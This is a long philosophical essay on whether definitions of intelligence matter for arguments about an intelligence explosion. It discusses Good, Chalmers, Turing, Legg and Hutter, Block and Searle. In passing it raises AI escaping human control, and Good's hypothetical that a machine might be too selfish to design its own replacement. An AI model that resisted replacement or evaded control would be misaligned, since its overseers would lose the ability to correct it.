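# Whether the definition of intelligence matters for arguments about superintelligence

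## The prediction of an intelligence explosion and the two ways to define intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. It would lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The idea goes back to the early 1960s and underlies much of the worry that AI could escape human control. Critics often respond by disputing the word "intelligence", saying that machines only calculate or that intelligence is not a single thing that can grow. Some of these objections would defeat the prediction if true, while others could be true without refuting it. Telling them apart requires checking what "intelligence" means at each step of the argument.

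### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic prediction of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human and could design even better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

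Much of Good's argument rests on his definition. He never had to show that a highly intelligent machine would also be skilled at engineering, because a machine that surpassed people at everything except engineering would not be ultraintelligent in his sense. The definition does not settle whether anyone can build such a machine, or whether a machine that outdoes human designers can also improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed the second question in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that humans will have designed the first machine more intelligent than they are, so if that machine can design something more intelligent than any human could design, it can design something more intelligent than itself. Similar reasoning applies to its successor.

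Good had described the route in more everyday terms in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they could probably match a baby, and for slightly more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also considered that the machine might be too selfish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that there was none.

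### Chalmers's levels and premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see what they had to deny. He distinguished three levels. "AI" in his usage is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

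1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than many believers in the explosion expect. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

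For the equivalence premise, Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and that the result would be AI. He also argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it too. Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people first reach AI. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to produce greater intelligence. Machine learning is different because researchers can usually improve a working learning algorithm.

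The amplification premise restates Good's argument in explicit steps. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that every machine AIₙ creates a successor that exceeds it by at least δ. After k further generations, intelligence has risen by at least kδ, which is enough to reach AI++ if k is large enough. This supposition requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence yields at least a proportionate gain in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

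He regarded this as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. Returns might diminish. If a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5% and so on, the machines would keep improving but never get more than about 21% above their starting point. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better at designing intelligent systems. Good's definition rules out that last possibility for the first ultraintelligent machine, which has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, including design. The possibility remains open under a general measure of intelligence, so supporters of the argument who define intelligence differently have different burdens of proof.

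All three premises depend, as Chalmers stated openly, on there being such a thing as intelligence and on its being comparable between systems. Without that, he wrote, the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense. He made the simplifying assumption that some measure assigns a value to any system, and later offered a version of the argument that does not use the concept of intelligence. He also conceded that the choice of measure matters. Equal steps on one scale become smaller and smaller on a logarithmic one, so a measure on which the argument succeeds can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails. He therefore allowed only measures that agree well enough with ordinary judgements of who or what is more intelligent.

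### Functional and intrinsic definitions

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted that many people were rushing to assure the public that the machine was not actually intelligent. Kasparov later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

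Both halves of Kasparov's remark are reasonable, and each fits a different way of defining intelligence. Under a functional definition, intelligence depends only on what a system does or achieves. By this definition, if chess is the only task, Deep Blue is at least as intelligent as Kasparov, whom it beat. An intrinsic definition also requires the system to have certain inner features, such as consciousness, understanding or a particular kind of process. Someone who uses an intrinsic definition has to ask how Deep Blue chose its moves, and may well decide that a very fast search through positions is not intelligence.

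*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives an unusually exact intrinsic definition of intelligence. Under the doctrine Block calls psychologism, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could respond identically to every actual and possible stimulus and still differ in that processing. Block's condition does not mention consciousness, so a person can hold an intrinsic definition without any view on whether machines have experiences.

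Most people who predict superintelligence use a functional definition, or something close to one. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the more familiar wording, about exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote this wording together with his comment that the definition is "noncommittal" about subjective experience. They also quote an endnote from the book on whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. Bostrom disagrees with the philosopher John Searle and thinks a machine could, but calls the question irrelevant to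 the book's concerns.

In the 1998 paper, Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, partly because "they are not intellects", which sounds like a condition on what a thing is rather than on what it can do. His other reason was that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This second reason is functional and is enough to exclude them.

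Chalmers stipulated a functional definition for his argument, in which intelligence is a matter of behaviour and behavioural dispositions, and behaviour means physical outputs. He chose this definition because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

A functional definition of intelligence does not have to treat every win alike. Good complained that a chess program would sometimes beat a grandmaster by using a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". Although this seems to be a worry about the program's internal workings, he responded by changing the test. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. A program that still won would have shown a broader ability without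 anyone having to examine how it worked.

### Functionalism is a different thing

A functional definition of intelligence need not be an application of functionalism, though readers who know some philosophy of mind may take it for one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalism is the view that what makes something a pain, a thought or a desire is its role in the system it belongs to, meaning its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. On a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire to be rid of the state. Some kind of nerve activity may play that role in humans. If a state of silicon played it in a hypothetical Martian, the Martian would be in pain too.

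For functionalists, what matters is how a mind is organised inside, not what it is made of. Logical behaviourists, by contrast, held that talk of mental states is just talk of dispositions to behave. But a skilled actor can display pain behaviour without feeling pain, and a man who believes it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Functionalists explain such cases by appealing to the person's other mental states. Once inner states count, two systems with the same outputs can differ mentally. Someone who says that intelligence requires understanding, and who explains understanding by its causal role, is a functionalist with an intrinsic definition of intelligence.

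Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on his view about inner organisation. He thinks that a system in our world that duplicated a person's internal computational structure as well as their outputs would duplicate the important inner aspects of mentality. A reader who rejects that view still has to answer the argument's three premises, because the intelligence they mention consists of outputs.

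### Three objections that sound alike

Kasparov's alarm clock can stand for at least three different complaints about machines.

Someone who says that Deep Blue was not intelligent may mean that it had no real intelligence, however well it played chess. According to Chalmers, Searle and Block both argued that even emulating a human brain would not be enough to give a machine a mind or make it intelligent. This objection is about what counts as intelligence, and a person can make it without expecting the machine to perform any worse.

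The remark can also be a prediction about performance. On this reading, Deep Blue would fail outside chess because it lacked something, perhaps understanding. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on his paper, discusses three critics who come close to this view. Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn worried that AI would leave out understanding, embodiment and culture respectively. Chalmers replied that the argument still works if intelligence is equated with understanding, because the reasons to expect human-level AI are equally reasons to expect human-level understanding. He also replied that engineers can supply bodies and culture. This is a fair answer to critics who think the ingredient is only missing so far. It is weaker against someone who holds that performance depends on the ingredient and that no artificial system could ever have it.

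Or the point may be that chess is one skill among many and measures nothing more general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent paper that opposes treating intelligence as a single linear quantity, warns against inferring broad capacities from excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test. The paper also warns that a highly capable system may fail at something that looks obvious, and that this failure alone does not show that the system lacks outstanding general intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related doubt in his commentary on Chalmers, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

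People switch between these complaints without noticing, and then treat evidence for one as evidence for another. For instance, an argument that Deep Blue understood nothing does not show that later machines will be unable to do science. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that "not truly intelligent" could be a correct description of a machine that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best human scientists, but such a machine would still have an enormous effect on the world.

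Chalmers had hoped that numbering his premises would oblige sceptics to say which one they rejected. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics among his commentators, and found that only three of them engaged with the arguments in detail. Asking which premise each objection would make false is still the best way to sort the objections. The objection that machines lack real intelligence falsifies the equivalence premise if "AI" is defined intrinsically, but doesn't falsify any premise if it is defined functionally. The objection that machines lack something they need in order to perform would, if correct, falsify a premise under either definition, though which premise depends on where performance fails. If intelligence is not one measurable thing, the extension and amplification premises have no clear meaning as they stand, and need to be restated before anyone can judge whether they are true.

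## The view that intelligence is what a system achieves

Someone who defines intelligence by outputs can ask a critic of machine intelligence to name a task the machine will fail. If the critic names one, people can test that prediction. If the critic expects no failures, the dispute is only about a word. This is the main attraction of functional definitions. It is less clear whether they capture what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, or how they should rank two systems that are good at different things.

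### Turing's test

The best-known version comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he considered the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that if the meaning of the words depended on common usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

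Turing's test uses typed messages so that physical differences don't affect the result. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess.

Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion." He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Kasparov's remark about the alarm clock suggests that this second prediction was too optimistic.

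Turing offered his test as a sufficient condition for thinking, so a machine that fails it may still be intelligent. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass the test.

The Turing test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. Block gave the example of a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Judges can also mistake a person for a machine. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a person who failed a Turing test because a judge thought no human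 could know so much about Shakespeare.

A more basic problem for forecasts about superintelligence is that the test stops at the human level. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. A machine that could add instantly and correctly would have to hide that ability in order to pass. The test can therefore help show that a machine has reached the human level in conversation, but not how far beyond that level it has gone.

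### Why forecasters settle for outputs

Chalmers's stipulation that intelligence is a matter of behaviour has a narrower purpose than Turing's proposal. Chalmers only wanted to set aside the objections of Searle and Block, not to dismiss questions about understanding as meaningless. The stipulation also supports his argument, because if intelligence means behaviour, the step from emulating a brain to having human-level AI follows almost by definition.

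A stipulated definition cannot be false, so a critic gains little by objecting that intelligence is really something else. The critic could still show that the conclusion is uninteresting under this definition. Chalmers's defence is that such machines would transform the world in any case. This seems right, and it does not depend on any theory of mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Over the last thirty years, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that explains the difference. They apply the label to capabilities, not to the processes that produce them, and they worry about machines that are "radically capable at predicting and steering the world", meaning machines that are very good at working out what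 will happen and acting to bring about a chosen outcome. They add that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry of combustion.

The fire comparison shows that something can be dangerous before anyone has defined it. It helps less with the prediction of an intelligence explosion, because that prediction is about growth. To predict how fast a fire will spread, and whether it will die down on its own, we need at least some way of measuring it. Defining intelligence as "predicting and steering" does not by itself give us a way to tell which of two machines has more of it.

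### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter tried to create a scale of intelligence that runs from the simplest programs to the best possible agent. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and found that many describe an individual achieving a goal in surroundings it cannot fully anticipate. They summarized these by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range ...", and then expressed this mathematically.

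In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for each correct guess of the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, another guess may pay better, and an intelligent player would notice this after some rounds and switch. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but because the environment determines what earns reward, the same set-up can represent chess, puzzles or almost any other test.

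The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history of the interaction so far and gives the next action. The rule can involve chance, and the formula puts no condition on how the agent works inside.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
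- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
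- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments are weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10 and not 58, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

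Legg and Hutter define intelligence by expected achievement, so luck does not count. In one of their examples, a questioner points in turn to twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note for each yes. After a few rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time. Unknown to the player, a yes in the thirteenth round will get them shot. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

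Deep Blue also scores low on this measure, though it would score high in a comparison confined to chess. Chess is one fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded and usually repeats the best one. The crude learner could not play chess well, but it picks up simple regularities almost anywhere. Someone can therefore accept a functional definition of intelligence and still complain that Deep Blue is "only good at chess".

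AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Nobody can compute K exactly either, which is why Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

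In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) raised the problem that his own measure of intelligence has a maximum, which seems to leave no room for an explosion. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, nothing could be more intelligent than a player who never makes a mistake, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although following it would take an enormous amount of computation. If a chess program's intelligence I climbs towards a maximum of 1, it never explodes, but the same progress goes to infinity on the rescaled measure 1/(1 − I). This is a concrete case of what Chalmers had conceded in general terms, that rescaling can make the argument succeed or fail.

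Hutter thought the original scale more plausible for chess, since a program close to the maximum is not infinitely better than one slightly further away. He did not conclude that an intelligence explosion is impossible, because that depends on how far humans are below the maximum. He doubted that they are near it but could not rule it out, and he added that even a tiny advantage in score might decide which agent wins a contest for power.

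### How the weights decide who is more intelligent

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5125 | 0.475 |

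A's total is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125, and B's is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475. A therefore counts as more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three environments. If all three counted equally, B would score higher, with an average of about 0.57 to A's 0.4.

Legg and Hutter would say that complexity determines the weights, so they are not arbitrary. But complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Suppose that on a different machine the third environment took 1 bit to describe and the first took 3. The weights would then be 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and A's total would fall to 0.2125 while B's rose to 0.5125, even though neither agent had changed.

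For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing machines alters K by no more than the length of that program. A fixed number of extra bits makes little difference to the complexity of a very long string, but in the example above a shift of two bits was enough to multiply or divide a weight by four. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why a change of machine adds only a fixed number of errors in prediction, while a badly chosen machine can be disastrous for an agent like AIXI.

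Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be large. For any agent a computer could run, some choice of weights brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. Depending on the weights, an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum, and AIXI can score almost zero.

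In the proof for AIXI, Leike and Hutter take the first action that AIXI would take and define an environment in which this action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the highest reward forever. They then give that environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

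Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, so someone could object that these cases are rigged, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. They describe an earlier attempt to find the simplest universal machines by looking at how easily machines can imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that have a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem.

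*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in decision making across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for Legg and Hutter's particular weights. These positions are consistent, because the general idea that intelligence is what a system achieves does not depend on how Legg and Hutter add achievements up.

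The idea of superintelligence may survive this result. Even if the weights are arbitrary, a claim that a machine is more intelligent than people need not be, because some comparisons don't depend on the weights. For example, an agent C with rewards of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7 would beat A and B in all three environments, so it would score higher than both whatever the weights were.

That solution fails if the comparison covers every computable environment, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first for what it does where they diverge and punishes the second. Some environments even punish every sensible action and reward stupid ones.

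But people who worry about superintelligence have a narrower range of tasks in mind than all computable environments. Bostrom's definition mentions "virtually all domains of interest", such as science, strategy and persuasion, and one system can be better than another at everything on a limited list like that. A machine that did better than people in virtually all of those domains would count as more intelligent unless most of the weight went to the few exceptions. Arbitrary weights are a bigger problem when comparing systems that are nearly equal. This matters for Chalmers's version of the argument, in which each generation of machines exceeds the last by at least δ, because a slight change in the weights could turn a small gain into a loss.

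### Speed and resources

Some people who predict an intelligence explosion score an agent on the resources it uses as well as on how well it does. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon define intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, where optimisation power is an agent's ability to bring about the outcomes it prefers across many domains. If two machines solve the same problems but one needs a thousand times as much computation, it is natural to say the other works more intelligently.

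Legg and Hutter considered defining intelligence relative to the computation a system uses, but rejected the idea. If a rat had human-level abilities to learn and solve problems, they wrote, nobody would think it more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They treated intelligence per unit of computation as an important quantity and a goal for engineers, but as separate from intelligence itself.

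The ratio of achievement to resources is also less useful than achievement alone for judging danger. A machine that achieves twice as much as its predecessor with four times the electricity is half as intelligent on this definition, although it can do more to the world. If its owners can pay for the electricity, the people it affects will care about what it does and not about the ratio. But efficiency affects how many such machines anyone could afford to run and how quickly they could build more. A forecaster therefore needs to know both what a machine achieves and what resources it uses, not just the ratio between them.

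*On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) also includes time in its definition. Sritriratanarak and Garcia start from black-box testing, in which an engineer feeds inputs to a product and checks the outputs without seeing how it works inside. They want a definition that people could apply to any system this way, so that nobody could dismiss a machine because "that's not how humans think". Their formula adds up how good a system's knowledge is, how good its plans are relative to the time it takes to make them, and how quickly all of this improves with experience. They include time because a system with correct knowledge and no deadline could find the best plan by trying everything.

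Their argument calls for treating the system as a black box, but their formula depends partly on what is inside it. The formula defines the quality of a system's knowledge as how closely its internal model of the world matches the real world, and an observer who sees only outputs cannot inspect that model. They also admit that they have not worked out how to measure the formula's terms. People who try to define intelligence purely from the outside often run into a similar difficulty, because they also want to mention how much work happens inside the system.

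Chalmers, by contrast, assumed that speed and intelligence are independent, so making a machine run faster does not make it more intelligent. Hutter examined this assumption by asking what would happen if different parts of a system ran faster.

If an agent and its whole environment speed up together, as might happen to a society of simulated people running on faster computers, nothing changes from the inside. The simulated people think faster, but everything around them happens faster too, so they can't notice the change unless they can see a clock outside. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, and its decisions should improve. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision, which should also help, as long as it can process the information. So extra speed can greatly improve how well an agent acts or make no difference,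 depending on what speeds up.

Hutter then asked whether, if two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, the faster one is more intelligent. He leaned towards treating speed as a separate matter, but found it hard to draw a clear line. The line is hard to draw in chess, for example, because a program that plays by searching ahead can search further before its clock runs out if it runs faster, and so play better moves. With enough computing power, it could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end.

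Under a functional definition, whether speed counts towards intelligence depends on whether the tests have deadlines. A slow machine and a fast one that give the same answers are equally intelligent if time is unlimited, but a deadline makes a late answer a failure, so speed becomes part of what the machine achieves. Real tasks usually have deadlines, even if only competitors set them. It is therefore hard to keep speed out of a definition based on outputs, unless one excludes it by stipulation, as Chalmers does. His stipulation implies that a machine with the abilities of a good human scientist that ran a thousand times faster would not be AI+ in his sense, though it could do centuries of work in a year.

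### Block's lookup table

Under all these definitions, good enough outputs are sufficient for intelligence. Block argued that they are not, but first he made the opposing view as strong as he could. Because judges can be gullible, he supposed that someone could define a sensible reply without relying on a judge's opinion. He then considered the view that intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. The word "capacity" allows a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, to count as intelligent.

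Block then described a machine that has this capacity. The number of strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour is very large but finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always says something sensible, and stores them in the machine. The second speaker's replies might be those that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

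The machine passes any one-hour test of conversation, and for a longer test the programmers could in principle prepare longer strings. Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun in advance. Block also argued that the idea extends beyond conversation. An intelligent being could have senses that deliver only a finite number of different signals, like a camera that produces pictures made of black and white dots. Programmers could then, in principle, list every possible sequence of signals over a given period and store a suitable action for each one. The resulting robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

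The obvious reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. An exchange of 100 words takes only about a minute of ordinary talk, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible exchanges of that length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ strings. Block also described a smaller version that stores a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 100 words, that version still has to cover up to 10²⁰⁰ possibilities.

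This reply does not refute Block's argument about what intelligence is, because that argument only needs an example that is possible in principle. If someone defined a prime number as an odd number, it would be no defence that the counterexamples were too large to write down. But the reply is a strong one for people who judge actual machines by their outputs. No machine could hold a long and varied conversation by looking up whole conversations, so any machine that does hold one must have some way of producing suitable replies to sentences that nobody prepared it for. Even on Block's view, then, outputs can be very good evidence of what goes on inside, provided the test is broad enough that nobody could have stored the answers.

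Legg and Hutter called their approach "unabashedly functional". They accepted that an agent with a very high score counts as very intelligent even if it works from a gigantic table, rather than relying on such a machine being impossible. They care that it can solve a huge range of problems. They said much the same about Searle's argument that a system could give the right answers and understand nothing. The table is not a far-fetched case for their measure, at least mathematically. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can get as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do for a large enough number of initial steps and then repeating a single action. The program loses almost nothing because later rewards count for so little in their version of the measure.

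Another reply is to redefine intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used. The table uses such enormous resources that its intelligence would be practically zero. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also exclude tables, but for a different reason. Following the AI researcher François Chollet, they separate skill at a task from intelligence, and they use a lookup table as an example of perfect skill without intelligence.

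The new definition gives the answer most people want, but it gives up part of the original position. Two machines could produce identical outputs and still differ in intelligence, because one uses a compact program and the other a table larger than the universe. Intelligence would then depend partly on how a system produces its outputs, as Block argued. The concession is limited, because applying the definition requires knowing only the size of the machinery and the resources it uses, not whether it understands or is conscious.

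Counting resources also misses Block's objection to the table. He described a man named Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones appears to play brilliant chess with almost no effort of his own, so a definition that rewarded efficiency would rate him very highly unless it also counted the grandmasters' effort. Block's complaint, which does not depend on size, is that Jones's performance echoes someone else's intelligence.

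A defender of functional definitions could exclude Jones by changing the test, as Good did with memorised chess openings. Jones could no longer play well if one of the grandmasters were removed. No similar change would reveal a weakness in Block's table, because its programmers have prepared it for everything that could happen within the time limit. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, maintains that the table is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is correct, a purely functional definition could exclude the table. But a defender of this view has to find a fault in the table's behaviour, and Block designed the table so that every reply would be sensible.

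Block also answered the charge that he was merely giving the word a new meaning. He pointed out that people ordinarily judge intelligence by performance but accept that performance can mislead them. Someone who had thought Jones a genius would take it back on learning how he did it. That seems a fair report of how people use the word, so a functional definition departs from ordinary usage in at least some imaginable cases, and people who adopt one need a reason. Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Soares adopt one because they want to predict effects on the world.

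His argument denies intelligence only to systems that produce intelligent behaviour by replaying what someone else worked out beforehand. It does not require intelligent beings to think as humans do. If Martians behaved like people but had very different psychological mechanisms, he wrote, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also held that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems by general methods, the intelligence it showed would belong to the machine rather than its designers.

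A machine that looks up its replies in a table could not start an intelligence explosion. The programmers wrote every reply in the table, so any design it contains for a better machine is one they could have worked out themselves, given enough time. Filling a table with the replies of a system more intelligent than any human team would require building that system first.

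## The view that real intelligence needs a mind, whatever the output

Block was willing to call a machine intelligent if it solved problems by general methods, but John Searle held that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program, however well the program works. On his view, a computer that designed better computers would only be behaving as if it were intelligent. In 2014 he used this view to dismiss the danger that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*. Searle's claims about minds are hard to refute and would matter a great deal if true, but they don't support that dismissal.

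### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, began with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A listener would say that the man did not eat the hamburger, although that detail is not in the story, and Schank's program could give the same kind of answer. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle called their view strong AI. He did not object to what he called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

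To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by shape, and he hands back the symbols the rules specify. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story, background information and questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers. Eventually his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He also answers questions about English stories, and the people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English stories. He has everything a program could give a computer, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

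The best-known objection is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents can reply that the man's head would now hold two systems, one of which understands Chinese without the other knowing it. Searle anticipated this reply and wrote that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. That fairly describes what the man notices, but the two sides disagree about whether his awareness settles the matter.

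Other critics suggested that a computer might understand what its words referred to if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responded by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. Another proposal was a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In Searle's version, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. If Searle is right about the pipes, the brain emulation that Chalmers relied on for his first premise would reproduce a person's behaviour but not their mind.

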